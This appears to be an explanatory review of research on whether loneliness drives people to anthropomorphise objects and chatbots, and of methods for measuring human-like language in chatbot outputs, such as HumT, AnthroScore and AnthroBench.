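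Loneliness raised both belief in supernatural beings and the tendency to describe pets as supportive. The frightened group is an important comparison because lonely people tend to be unhappy, and any unhappiness might change how people rate things. Fear did not have the same effect, so the result is specific to feeling alone, or at least isn't produced by every bad mood.

*Cast Away* is an awkward choice of film, however, because its main character befriends a volleyball. The clip may have prompted viewers who knew the story to anthropomorphise by reminding them of this, and not only by making them feel lonely. Under the theory, the effect of that reminder would be cognitive, not motivational.

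The gadget correlation rests on only 20 participants, as a reviewer notes in the published peer review, Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* With 20 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Because only large correlations reach significance in a sample this small, a significant result is likely to overstate the true effect.

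### Reminding people of someone they trust

If the wish for company leads people to attribute human qualities to objects, satisfying that wish should reduce the attribution. Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) tested this prediction in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* describes the procedure. The 178 participants, recruited online, first completed questionnaires on loneliness, self-esteem, the need to belong and attachment style. Some then thought of someone important to them whom they could trust, listed six of that person's traits, imagined being together and wrote a few sentences about how it felt. The others did the same for an acquaintance. Everyone then read about four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the bedside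 table, and rated their human qualities.

Lonelier people again attributed more human qualities to the gadgets, this time in a sample nearly nine times as large as the original. People who had written about someone close attributed fewer than people who had written about an acquaintance, as expected if a wish for company drives attribution. Because the researchers assigned the writing task at random, this difference is evidence of a causal effect.

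The lower ratings could also come from a contrast effect. A participant who has just spent several minutes writing about her sister's kindness and humour has a vivid standard of what a person is like, so an alarm clock would seem less human to her than to someone who had written about a man from the accounts department. This would lower the ratings without changing anyone's need for company. A third group who wrote about an admired stranger might have separated the two explanations.

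In the questionnaires, attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did. Attachment anxiety combines an intense desire for closeness with a fear of abandonment and a constant watch for signs of rejection. Attachment avoidance, the tendency to keep other people at a distance, did not predict anthropomorphism. Bartz took the difference to mean that anthropomorphism reflects an active search for support, which avoidant people don't make even though they may be just as alone as anxious people.

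### The replication with 885 people

Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, retested the 2008 correlations in an American online sample of 885 people. They examined whether chronic loneliness was related to seeing human qualities in the original gadgets and in pets, and to belief in supernatural beings. The study was a registered report, so reviewers judged the plan before data collection and publication did not depend on the results. In a sample this size, a correlation of only about 0.07 is statistically significant.

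A replication study found weak to no support for the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. The editor called the result broadly a non-replication (Chambers, 2024, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*). In the same data, however, people attributed fewer human qualities to gadgets they thought they could control, as the three-factor theory's account of effectance motivation predicts.

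*Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, the replicators' public response to reviewer John Protzko, gives several reasons for caution. Most participants answered at or near the bottom of the scale (a floor effect). If nearly everybody says that an alarm clock has no feelings, there is little variation for loneliness to explain. The replicators could not tell whether the original participants had answered differently, because the 2008 article did not report average ratings for the gadgets. The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, so the people who humanised gadgets were often not the people who humanised pets or believed in spirits. The replicators' main lesson was that researchers should validate such measures before using them.

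The floor effect is a problem, but it can't explain the whole result, because controllability predicted the same ratings. The weak correlations among the measures are a more serious problem, and they weaken the 2008 studies as much as the replication. Those studies used gadgets, gods and dogs on the assumption that people's responses to all three reflect one tendency. Without that assumption, we can learn little about the others from evidence about one, and even less about chatbots.

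Protzko argued that the replicators were in a trap, since critics could say the study was no longer a replication if it used current gadgets, or that times had changed if it kept the old ones, as it did. Xiao and colleagues agreed that outdated gadgets might have contributed to the failure, but pointed out that both complaints are easy to make once the results are known. They thought it better to study how such design choices affect results across many replications.

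They are right about how to judge a replication. For chatbots, the simpler problem is that gadgets such as alarm clocks, old or new, cannot write "I know how that feels". The replication is strong evidence that loneliness has little effect on how people describe gadgets in a questionnaire. However, it repeated only the correlations, not the experiments that tried to make people feel lonely. According to Chambers, later experiments of that kind have given mixed results.

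### Lacking company and wanting it

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished, 78 of them in the chatbot group.

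On the first day, before anyone knew which task was coming, participants filled in a twenty-item loneliness scale with statements such as "I lack companionship". They also rated three statements about wanting or needing someone to talk to, support, or company at that moment. On days 7, 14 and 21 they rated Replika or the word games on 22 items covering feelings such as fear and love, consciousness, abilities such as planning and remembering, and general human-likeness.

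Before collecting their data, Guingrich and Graziano predicted that loneliness and the desire for company would both be linked to how much people anthropomorphised Replika. Only the desire for company was, with a correlation of 0.40 overall and between 0.34 and 0.45 at the separate surveys. The correlation for loneliness on the first day was 0.03, and it stayed close to zero at each of the three later surveys.

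Among people who rated the word games, the correlation between their ratings and the desire for company was 0.07, even though some of them treated the game as a sort of opponent. This suggests that people who want company don't simply attribute a bit more feeling to everything. Wanting company seems to matter when the thing being rated could plausibly provide some.

The experiment assigned people to a task, not to a level of desire for company, so something else about them could explain the 0.40 correlation. Guingrich and Graziano looked for rival explanations among 29 characteristics measured on the first day. In the more conservative of their two statistical models, the desire for company remained a predictor, but its coefficient was only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for positive personal attitudes to AI. The other model retained 20 predictors for 78 people, which is too many for any one of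 them to mean much. In that model, people with better social health anthropomorphised Replika more, which a deprivation theory would not predict.

The anthropomorphism score also measures more than belief in a mind, because one of its four scales uses Godspeed-style items, which mix attribution with human-likeness. The sample was only 78 people, so the true correlation with loneliness could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25, and a small effect is still possible. The study makes it unlikely that loneliness matters as much as the desire for company does.

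Loneliness may not always come with a wish for company. Guingrich and Graziano point to work suggesting that long-term loneliness can make people distrust others and feel less motivated to approach them, and that people who have been excluded sometimes avoid contact to protect themselves. On this view, loneliness is a lack of company, while Epley's theory depends on wanting it. Guingrich and Graziano's loneliness scale does include statements that describe only a person's circumstances, such as "My social relationships are superficial", which someone might agree with without being bothered. The distinction between lacking company and wanting it fits with what Bartz and her colleagues found for attachment anxiety and avoidance.

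Sociality motivation has always meant the wish for contact, so a defender of the theory can fairly say that the 2008 studies and their replication used a poor proxy for it. But the newer data do not support the theory's most quoted prediction, that people without enough connection will anthropomorphise more.

Some experiments with robots give further reason to distinguish lacking company from wanting it. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies that Jianning Dang and Li Liu ran in China. In the first, 299 adults recalled feeling connected to others, recalled feeling disconnected from them, or did neither, and then watched a man knock over a robot. Those who recalled feeling connected attributed the most thought, pain and free will to the robot, even after the researchers controlled for good mood. Those who recalled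 feeling disconnected did not differ from the comparison group.

In the later studies, Dang and Liu traced the effect to interest in interacting with robots. Feeling connected was associated with more interest, and people with more interest attributed more human qualities to robots. In the third study, they manipulated this interest. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements, and the researchers then told them that they had a high or low interest in robots. Those told they had a high interest attributed more human qualities to both a receptionist robot and a companion robot. Participants may have guessed from this feedback what answers the researchers hoped for, and nobody in these studies met a robot.

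These results conflict with those of Bartz and her colleagues, who found that thinking about a close relationship lowered attribution. The type of object might explain the conflict. Only someone who badly needs a friend would look for one in an alarm clock, whereas a robot built to interact is a possible new acquaintance, and contented, sociable people may be more open than lonely people to meeting it. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, chatbots belong in the same category as robots, and loneliness will poorly predict who attributes minds to them.

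The comparison with hunger fits Replika no better. If chatting with it satisfied the need for company, people who chatted daily should have wanted company less than people who played word games, but at first they wanted it more. On day 7 the chatbot group averaged 1.95 on the five-point scale, against 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14 but had gone by day 21. Chatting with a chatbot may increase the wish for company without satisfying it, or a daily conversation may simply keep company on people's minds. Both averages are low, since a 2 on this scale means "a little", so the sample contained few people who badly wanted company.

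### Who seeks out a chatbot

Loneliness is a better predictor of who goes to a chatbot for company. The largest study to follow people over time is Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*. It surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months.

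People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey, or who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection, tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later. More chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation at the next survey, but it did not predict a drop in broader social connection. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question about a feeling, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* explains that Dunn expects a feeling to shift more easily than people's settled views of their social lives.

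Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about the conclusions. Their outcome, use for "social purposes," combined regular conversation and companionship with asking for advice about life decisions, which people also seek from websites and horoscopes. People who went through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not turn to chatbots more, which fits poorly with the idea of a hunger for company. Friends may step in after a breakup, or a burst of chatbot use may come and go within four months.

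Users of companion chatbots mostly give reasons other than companionship for starting. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used such chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Curiosity about the technology made up about 31% of the reasons given for starting, entertainment 26% and companionship 12%. Among reasons for continuing, companionship fell to 10%. These figures are shares of all answers, and users could tick several reasons, so the proportion of people who wanted companionship may be higher. Some may also have preferred not to admit wanting it.

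In the same survey, people with longer chatbot sessions were slightly lonelier. The correlation was 0.10, which accounts for 1% of the variation in loneliness, and how often people used the chatbot was not significantly related to loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic chatbot use predicted loneliness much better. Liu and colleagues recruited only current users, so their survey can't show whether lonely people are more likely to start using chatbots. It does show that a typical companion app user need not be lonely.

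In a follow-up to the Replika experiment four weeks after the payments ended, 14 of the 65 respondents from the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group who had kept playing. The participants had volunteered for a paid study and were not looking for a friend, and they may well have enjoyed Wordle more.

Isolation modestly increases chatbot use, which is a finding about behaviour. Someone who is alone may open an app for the same reason she would turn on the radio. Neither the year-long study nor the survey of companion users tested whether lonely users are more likely to believe that a chatbot has a mind. Liu and colleagues measured empathy, attraction to the chatbot and its perceived similarity to the user, which are closely related to mind attribution, but they did not use a scale of mental states.

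### Feeling connected

There is less evidence on whether lonely people feel more connected to a chatbot, and most of it concerns how talking to one affects loneliness. People often report connection and rapport straight after talking to a chatbot, according to the Association for Psychological Science's account of Dunn's earlier work, but it is less clear whether those feelings last. In a later trial, Dunn and her colleagues randomly assigned first-year university students to message a supportive chatbot, message another student they didn't know, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who messaged another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did.

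UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* adds that the chatbot did appear to ease negative mood. It also reports Dunn's caution that the result may not hold for isolated older adults, since students have plenty of chances to meet people. The researchers suspect that the chatbot did less for loneliness because students received support without also giving it. A user who firmly believed that the chatbot had needs of its own would presumably feel that she was giving support too, so if the researchers are right, most of these students probably didn't believe that.

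A four-week experiment with 981 ChatGPT users points to a similar limit. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and detected no significant effects of either on loneliness or emotional dependence. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up somewhat lonelier and more dependent on it, as Guingrich and Graziano note in their summary. But these associations were small, and participants chose how long to spend, so lonelier people may just have stayed longer.

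Loneliness may affect the consequences of seeing a chatbot as humanlike more than it affects whether a person sees it that way. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) proposes that perceiving a companion as humanlike carries more risk of dependence for lonely users, who may treat it as a substitute for people. The paper cites evidence on both sides, including a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the very lonely. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with few social ties who go to companions for emotional support. People in distress are the most likely to want that support, so it is unclear whether companion use lowers well-being or low well-being leads people to use companions.

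Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. The comparison improves on the original hunger theory because it allows for relief that doesn't last. If a chatbot eases loneliness for an evening without ending it, the wish for company will return the next night, along with any effect that wish has on how a person interprets a chatbot saying "I know how that feels".

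## How human-like language in model outputs is measured

Lonely and contented users may interpret a chatbot's "I know how that feels" differently, but researchers can measure how often chatbots write such sentences from the text alone. Some look for particular expressions. Others use a language model to calculate how human a text sounds, or to label human-like language in whole conversations. These methods use different definitions of human-likeness and sometimes rank the same chatbots in opposite orders.

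### Which expressions count

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest list of human-like expressions. The team collected 395 exchanges from 50 sources, including news stories, research papers and social media posts, in which somebody had described a program's output as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers annotated every output, and the team added sources ten at a time until no new kinds of expression appeared. The resulting 19 types include expressions of emotion, of a relationship with the user, and of having a body, along with less obvious ones such as claims to privacy, appeals to rules, and remarks about the program's own limits.

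In one exchange, Google's Bard told a user discussing incense that it understood about cheaper brands because "I used to be the same way". DeVrio and colleagues count this as reciprocation, since Bard appears to share the user's experience, but the sentence also implies a past and a sense of smell. One output can belong to several types, so they add five broader things to look for: signs of inner states, a social position, a material existence, autonomy and skill in communicating.

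Several of their cases are hard to classify even with the list. A reader may take "I'm sorry" as a polite formula or as sincere remorse. "Not quite sure" may stop a user from relying on a wrong answer, but it also suggests that the program can judge the limits of its knowledge. Even "I'm just a language model!" may contribute to anthropomorphism, because a program that describes itself seems to have reflected on itself. The team therefore marked any expression that some reader might find human-like, and it claims no firm boundary between anthropomorphic expressions and others.

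The taxonomy lists possible output cues. It doesn't show how many readers respond to each one, or how often chatbots produce them. The researchers chose exchanges that somebody had already found remarkable, whereas most replies from most chatbots are less striking. Of the 50 sources, 15 concern Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became notorious for telling users that it loved them or that they were stubborn.

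A simpler division separates what a model writes about itself from how it behaves towards the user. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) adopts it from a 2024 paper by Akbulut and others. In self-referential text, the model describes itself in human terms, for instance by mentioning a childhood. In relational text, it treats the user as another person might, for instance by telling her that she was right to be upset. Relational text need not make any claim about the model, so a model trained never to claim feelings could still comfort, praise and agree with users.

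"I know how that feels" both comforts the user and claims an experience that the model hasn't had. A measure that gives the sentence a single score can't separate the two.

### Scoring the chatbot's own tone

A list will miss text that sounds human without using any listed phrase. HumT, short for human-like tone, avoids the problem by asking a language model who would be likely to say the text. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said". The probabilities come from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For a text s, the formula is:

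HumT(s) = log( (P(He said s) + P(She said s)) / P(It said s) )

GPT-2 learned from a large amount of web text, in which what people say differs from the wording of signs, manuals and reports. "Hello!" gets a positive score because it is much more typical of a person, while a string of computer code gets a negative one. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of the text, about fifty words, and averages 100 runs to reduce noise.

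As an example with invented numbers, suppose GPT-2 gives "He said I know how that feels" a probability of 3 in a billion, the version with "She said" 5 in a billion, and the version with "It said" 2 in a billion. The ratio is (3 + 5) / 2 = 4, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.39. Raising e (about 2.718) to the score recovers the ratio, so a score of 1.39 means the text is four times as probable with the human phrases as with the nonhuman one. A text four times as probable with "It said" would score −1.39.

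The published formula adds a text's probabilities after two human phrases and compares the sum with its probability after one nonhuman phrase. A text equally probable after all three would therefore score 0.69 rather than 0, so comparing the scores of two texts is safer than treating zero as the border between human and machine.

To check the score, four students who knew the project judged whether 60 model outputs and 60 web passages sounded as if they came from a human-like source. Their agreement was substantial, and the texts they judged human-like scored higher on average. Cheng's team found that people's answers scored higher than language models' answers to the same prompts, and that model answers scored higher than ordinary web text. They conclude that models acquire their human-like tone late in training, when developers teach them to converse, and not from the web pages they first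 learn from. However, most web pages are not conversations, so some of the gap between model answers and web text may be a difference of genre.

It is less certain that HumT measures only human-likeness. The team built a second set of scores by changing the phrases. To measure social closeness, for example, they compared "My friend said" with "The stranger said." HumT and closeness scores correlated at 0.87 across model outputs. The researchers take this as a finding about human-like language, which they think gives a misleading impression of intimacy. But both scores come from the same model, the same texts and nearly the same method, and such a high correlation suggests that they measure largely the same thing. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026), which uses the scores in an audit, makes a related point. The method treats a human style as warm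 and friendly, so it may overlook people who are cold or rude. DeVrio's list does include hostility, since an insult can seem as human as a compliment.

### Scoring how people write about AI

AnthroScore sounds similar and has the same lead author, but it measures something else. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, wanted to know how far writers describe technology as if it were a person. Their program finds each sentence that mentions a chosen thing, such as "the model" or "the algorithm", and blanks out the mention. RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, then estimates how likely human pronouns and nonhuman pronouns are to fill the gap. For a thing x in a sentence s:

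AnthroScore(x, s) = log( P(he, she and other human pronouns) / P(it and other nonhuman pronouns) )

A text's score is the average over all such sentences. A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a nonhuman one. Most technical writing scores far below zero. A random sample of sentences from research papers and news headlines averaged −3.28, which means a nonhuman pronoun is about 27 times as likely as a human one.

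The score often depends on the verb. A sentence about a system that "must decide" whether to accept a job scores high, while one about a model that somebody develops or uses scores low. The measure doesn't register denials well, since one of its high-scoring examples begins "Large language models don't actually think", which rejects the human comparison.

Researchers have used AnthroScore to track public and scientific language. Cheng's group applied it to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics and found that scores rose from 2007 to 2023, and that news headlines scored higher than the papers they reported. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) uses a looser criterion, counting any abstract with at least one sentence that scores above zero, and puts the share of such abstracts at 34% in January 2023 and 40% in December 2024. *AI as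 We Describe It* (2025) applies the AnthroScore formula to public discussion of language models in health.

None of this measures a chatbot's tone. AnthroScore works by blanking out a mention of the system, and a sentence such as "I know how that feels" does not name the system. The score is useful when users write about the chatbot afterwards. If a user's description of the conversation reads as if the chatbot were a "she", that is an indirect sign of what the user attributed to it. Ibrahim and her colleagues use AnthroScore this way, and use their own test for the chatbot's side of the conversation.

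### AnthroBench's simulated conversations

AnthroBench tests for fourteen behaviours in four groups. Three groups concern how a model refers to itself. The first is claims to personhood, which include sentience, a personal history, personal relationships and the use of first-person pronouns. The second is expressions of desires, emotions and agency, which are classed as internal states. The third is claims to physical embodiment, meaning having a body, moving and sensing. The fourth group is relational and consists of empathy, validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions as legitimate), relatability (sharing similar feelings or experiences) and explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user.

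The researchers wrote 30 short prompts for each group, 120 in all, meant to draw the behaviours out. One was "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro adapt every prompt to eight situations, two each in friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, which made 960 opening messages. In the coaching version of the childhood question, a user explains that she is burnt out, remembers when life was easier, and asks what the chatbot enjoyed as a kid.

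Each message started one conversation. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user, with instructions to write briefly and casually, avoid flattering the chatbot and stay on the subject of the first message. Each conversation lasted five turns, so each model tested produced 4,800 replies. The four models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all 2024 versions.

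A simple program counted the pronouns. Three language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged the other thirteen behaviours. Each judge received a reply, the definition of one behaviour and some examples that didn't qualify, then wrote a short explanation and a yes or no. The researchers left out examples that did qualify because these had led the judges to report the behaviour too often in pilot runs. Each judge answered three times, and its most frequent answer became its vote. A behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three judges voted for it. This adds up to 561,600 answers for each model tested.

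### What the four models did

The four models had similar profiles. Relationship-building was the most frequent group of behaviours, followed by first-person pronouns. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Claims to a body or a personal history were much rarer. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers train their models in similar ways, encouraging friendliness and discouraging stories about a childhood. The results fit that explanation, but the similarity could also come from giving all four models the same prompts from the same simulated user.

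Chatbots showed the most human-like behaviour in friendship conversations, followed by life coaching. Lonely users are likely to start the kinds of conversations in which a chatbot's replies most resemble a friend's.

The researchers put most weight on timing. For nine of the fourteen behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a single-turn test would have missed them. This is a good reason to test whole conversations, but it isn't evidence that the models became more human-like during a conversation. If a model had a constant 5% chance of showing a behaviour in each reply, about 78% of the first appearances over five turns would still come after the first turn.

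They also found that a reply with human-like behaviour tended to follow another such reply, especially for the rarer claims about bodies and inner states. They suggest that one reply sets a pattern for the next. However, the simulated user had instructions to stay on its opening question, and some openings asked directly about the chatbot's body or feelings. The topic of the conversation, such as the chatbot's childhood, could therefore also produce several human-like replies in a row.

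### Newer models and other conversations

Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, applied AnthroBench's definitions to eight models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote new conversations and used different judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 profiles. They also compared the models with people, which AnthroBench doesn't do. The human replies came from ESConv, a collection of conversations in which one person supports another through a difficulty.

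All eight models scored higher than the human supporters on empathy and validation, whether the user's messages became more personal, less personal, or first one and then the other. Results for relatability were mixed, and some models scored below the humans. People comforting each other evidently offer less explicit affirmation than chatbots do. In one example, a person reassured someone who was anxious about a test and then asked, "What was your score?" The comparison isn't exact, because the supporters were answering real people and the chatbots were answering another language model, about different problems.

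The same experiments show how much a cue count depends on the earlier conversation. Kwok and colleagues gave four of the models identical messages after different conversations, some of them full of painful disclosures. The replies differed reliably in about 14% of comparisons, including 11 of the 32 for relatability. GPT-4.1, for example, first praised a user's plan to keep the budget for a loft tight. After the user had confided something painful, it answered another remark about the budget with sympathy and told the user not to lose heart. Of the 38 differences that appeared after a stretch of vulnerable messages, 30 were still detectable four impersonal turns later, though the typical effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

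*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for more ordinary questions. The study put about 376,000 questions from country-themed Reddit forums to three small downloadable models from Meta, Google and Mistral, and checked the replies for nine of AnthroBench's behaviours. Each behaviour appeared in no more than about 15% of replies. Nearly all of the variation was in empathy, validation and emotions, much as in AnthroBench.

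These figures differ from AnthroBench's because its prompts were meant to elicit human-like behaviour and half of its situations were social, whereas many of the Reddit questions were requests for information. Pawar and colleagues also instructed their models to answer the user's question directly, which probably discouraged small talk. The rate of human-like language in chatbots depends on what people ask and on the operator's instructions, so neither figure is the true rate.

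### Three measures, three winners

Ayad and Mitra compared four models on 690 invented requests to judge who was wrong in an everyday quarrel. GPT 4.1 Mini had the highest HumT score and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest. Counting first-person pronouns reversed the order, since Gemini used them in 84% of its replies and GPT 4.1 Mini in 12%. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest share of replies with more than five words such as "think" and "know", at 68%, and GPT 4.1 Mini had the smallest, at 18%.

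These results are compatible. They differ mostly because HumT picked up relational warmth, while the pronoun count picked up self-reference. GPT 4.1 Mini tended to write sentences like "It sounds like your feelings are completely valid", which are warm but don't refer to the model. Gemini referred to itself more often, in cooler prose.

HumT covers only the opening of a reply, where pleasantries usually appear, while the pronoun count covers the whole reply. Counting words like "think" favours long replies, so without adjusting for length, a researcher can't tell whether a model sounds more thoughtful or just writes more. A claim that one chatbot is more human-like than another therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

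### How reliable are the judges?

AnthroBench doesn't need a word list because its judges can detect empathy in any wording. To compare the judges' labels with people's, Ibrahim and colleagues had 37 professional raters label 924 exchanges, with three raters for each. The table gives two results for every behaviour the judges labelled. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the human raters agreed with one another beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Precision measures how often the judges' combined labels, "present" or "absent", matched the human majority, weighted by how common each label was.

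| Group | Behaviour | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judges' precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood | Sentience | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Personhood | Personal history | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Personhood | Personal relationships | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Internal states | Desires | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Internal states | Emotions | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Internal states | Agency | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Embodiment | Having a body | 0.42 | 0.90 |
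| Embodiment | Movement | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Embodiment | Sensory input | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Relationship-building | Empathy | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Relationship-building | Validation | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Relationship-building | Relatability | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Relationship-building | Reference to a relationship | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Ibrahim and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.67 as the value below which agreement is poor, and all thirteen behaviours fall below it. They reply that ratings of subjective qualities often produce such figures, and that disagreements lower alpha sharply when a behaviour is rare. This defence works for references to a relationship, on which raters agreed 96% of the time, almost always that there were none. The few disagreements were enough to lower alpha to 0.10. The defence doesn't work for empathy, on which raters agreed only 56% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from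 tossing coins.

The agreement figures in the table complicate the main finding. Raters agreed most about concrete claims, such as having had a childhood or having moved about, which chatbots rarely make. They agreed much less about empathy and validation, the behaviours in which the newer models most clearly exceeded human supporters. The judges also did worst on empathy, but the raters had no shared standard for them to match. Judges agreed with individual raters about as often as raters agreed with each other, which is as much as can be expected, but the frequency of empathy in a model's profile is still an uncertain estimate. The finding for validation is somewhat more reliable.

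Pawar and colleagues report far better figures for the same behaviours. Two people each checked 150 labels per behaviour, and they accepted the judge's empathy labels 94% and 95% of the time. But they saw the judge's answer before deciding whether it was correct, which makes it easy to go along with a doubtful label, whereas AnthroBench's raters had to decide for themselves. Empathy was also rare in the Reddit replies, so many of the labels must have been uncontroversial "absent" ones. The high figures show that the judge seldom made mistakes a person would object to, but not that people would have picked out the same replies.

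The choice of judge also affects the results. For human-like behaviour, Pawar's team relied on one small model from Meta, which also judged its own replies. When they tried Google's Gemma as the judge on a test set, it agreed with the Meta model only 73% of the time. AnthroBench's majority vote among judges from three companies protects better against one judge's bias, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both a judge and a model under test.

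Using one judge to rate several qualities can also make those qualities appear linked. Pawar and colleagues found that replies written as if by a member of the local community were more likely to show empathy, validation and emotion. They warn that a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" could count towards both community membership and empathy, because the judges respond to the same first-person wording. They ask readers to treat the link as provisional until a different family of judges confirms it.

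### How realistic is the simulated user?

Crowdworkers rated 290 of AnthroBench's conversations for how human each side seemed. The simulated user averaged 4.46 out of 5 and the models under test averaged 3.47. The researchers take this as evidence that the simulated user was convincing. The ratings show that individual messages read like a person's, but not that real people would send those messages in that order. Real users change the subject, lose patience, or leave after two turns.

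When the researchers replaced the simulated user with GPT-4o or a newer Gemini, the frequencies of individual behaviours changed but the order of the four groups did not. They also tested GPT-4o with two simulated user personalities. It did slightly more relationship-building with a user who wanted emotional support and used slightly more first-person pronouns with a sceptical one. These checks make the broad ranking believable, at least for the two models they covered. The original Gemini profile remains a special case because the same model wrote both sides of the conversation.

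### What a count leaves out

Even a perfect judge would only establish that a cue is in the text. AnthroBench reports a separate rate for each of its fourteen behaviours and does not weight them, which is sensible because nobody knows how much a first-person pronoun should count relative to a declaration of friendship. "I am a program and I have no feelings" and "I missed you and I have no regrets" each contain two first-person pronouns, so they score the same on that measure.

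Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the behaviours on their list affect people in an experiment with 1,101 participants. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show many of the behaviours seemed more human than a version instructed to avoid them, which supports the list as a whole. But the instructions changed all four groups of behaviour together, so the result could come mostly from a few striking claims about having a body or a past, which the models almost never make without such instructions, and hardly at all from the validation common in their everyday replies.

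## How changes in a chatbot's wording change what users attribute to it

Ibrahim and colleagues tested two extremes of chatbot wording in an experiment with 1,101 people. They told one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that it was sentient, had a body and a personal history, and could befriend users and empathise with them. If a user suggested going for a run, it had to agree to come along. They told the other version not to claim or do any of this or use the word "I", and allowed it to tell users that it was only a language model.

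The researchers recruited adults online, randomly assigned each to one version, and gave them 10 to 20 minutes to discuss one of AnthroBench's eight situations, such as planning a trip. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. They could imagine how someone they knew would handle the conversation if that felt more comfortable, so some chats may have been partly role play.

### What people said about the two versions

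Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale, without the item on moving elegantly. The human-like version averaged 4.00 out of 5 and the plain version 3.25. The effect was clear, though the two groups' ratings overlapped a good deal. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one who had talked to the human-like version would have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

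The gap was 0.98 on the item from "machine-like" to "human-like", 0.91 on "artificial" to "lifelike", 0.60 on "unconscious" to "conscious", and 0.49 on "fake" to "natural". The 0.60 gap bears most directly on anthropomorphism because only the consciousness item is about having a mind. The other three can reflect human-likeness alone.

Even that figure is hard to interpret. The human-like chatbot had instructions to present itself as sentient, so participants who rated it conscious may have believed its claim rather than inferred consciousness from its style. The plain chatbot never claimed an inner life, yet its average rating was 3.23, slightly on the conscious side of the midpoint. Perhaps many people attribute a little consciousness to a program even when it writes impersonally. Or perhaps they take "conscious" to mean something like "alert and responsive", which would fit any chatbot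 that answers their questions.

The researchers also used a measure that doesn't mention human qualities. They asked participants for their impression of the chatbot in at least three sentences, then ran AnthroScore on the answers to estimate how likely a human pronoun was, compared with a nonhuman one, wherever the writer had mentioned the chatbot. In the typical description, a human pronoun was four times as likely as a nonhuman one for the human-like version and three times as likely for the plain version.

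Ibrahim and her colleagues take this as confirmation of the survey result. The difference is statistically significant but very small. If the test included every participant's description, its published result implies that a description of the human-like version outscored a description of the plain one in about 52% of random pairings, where 50% would mean no difference. The score may be too crude for descriptions as short as a paragraph. The two chatbots may also have left people with more similar ideas of what they had been talking to than the ratings suggest.

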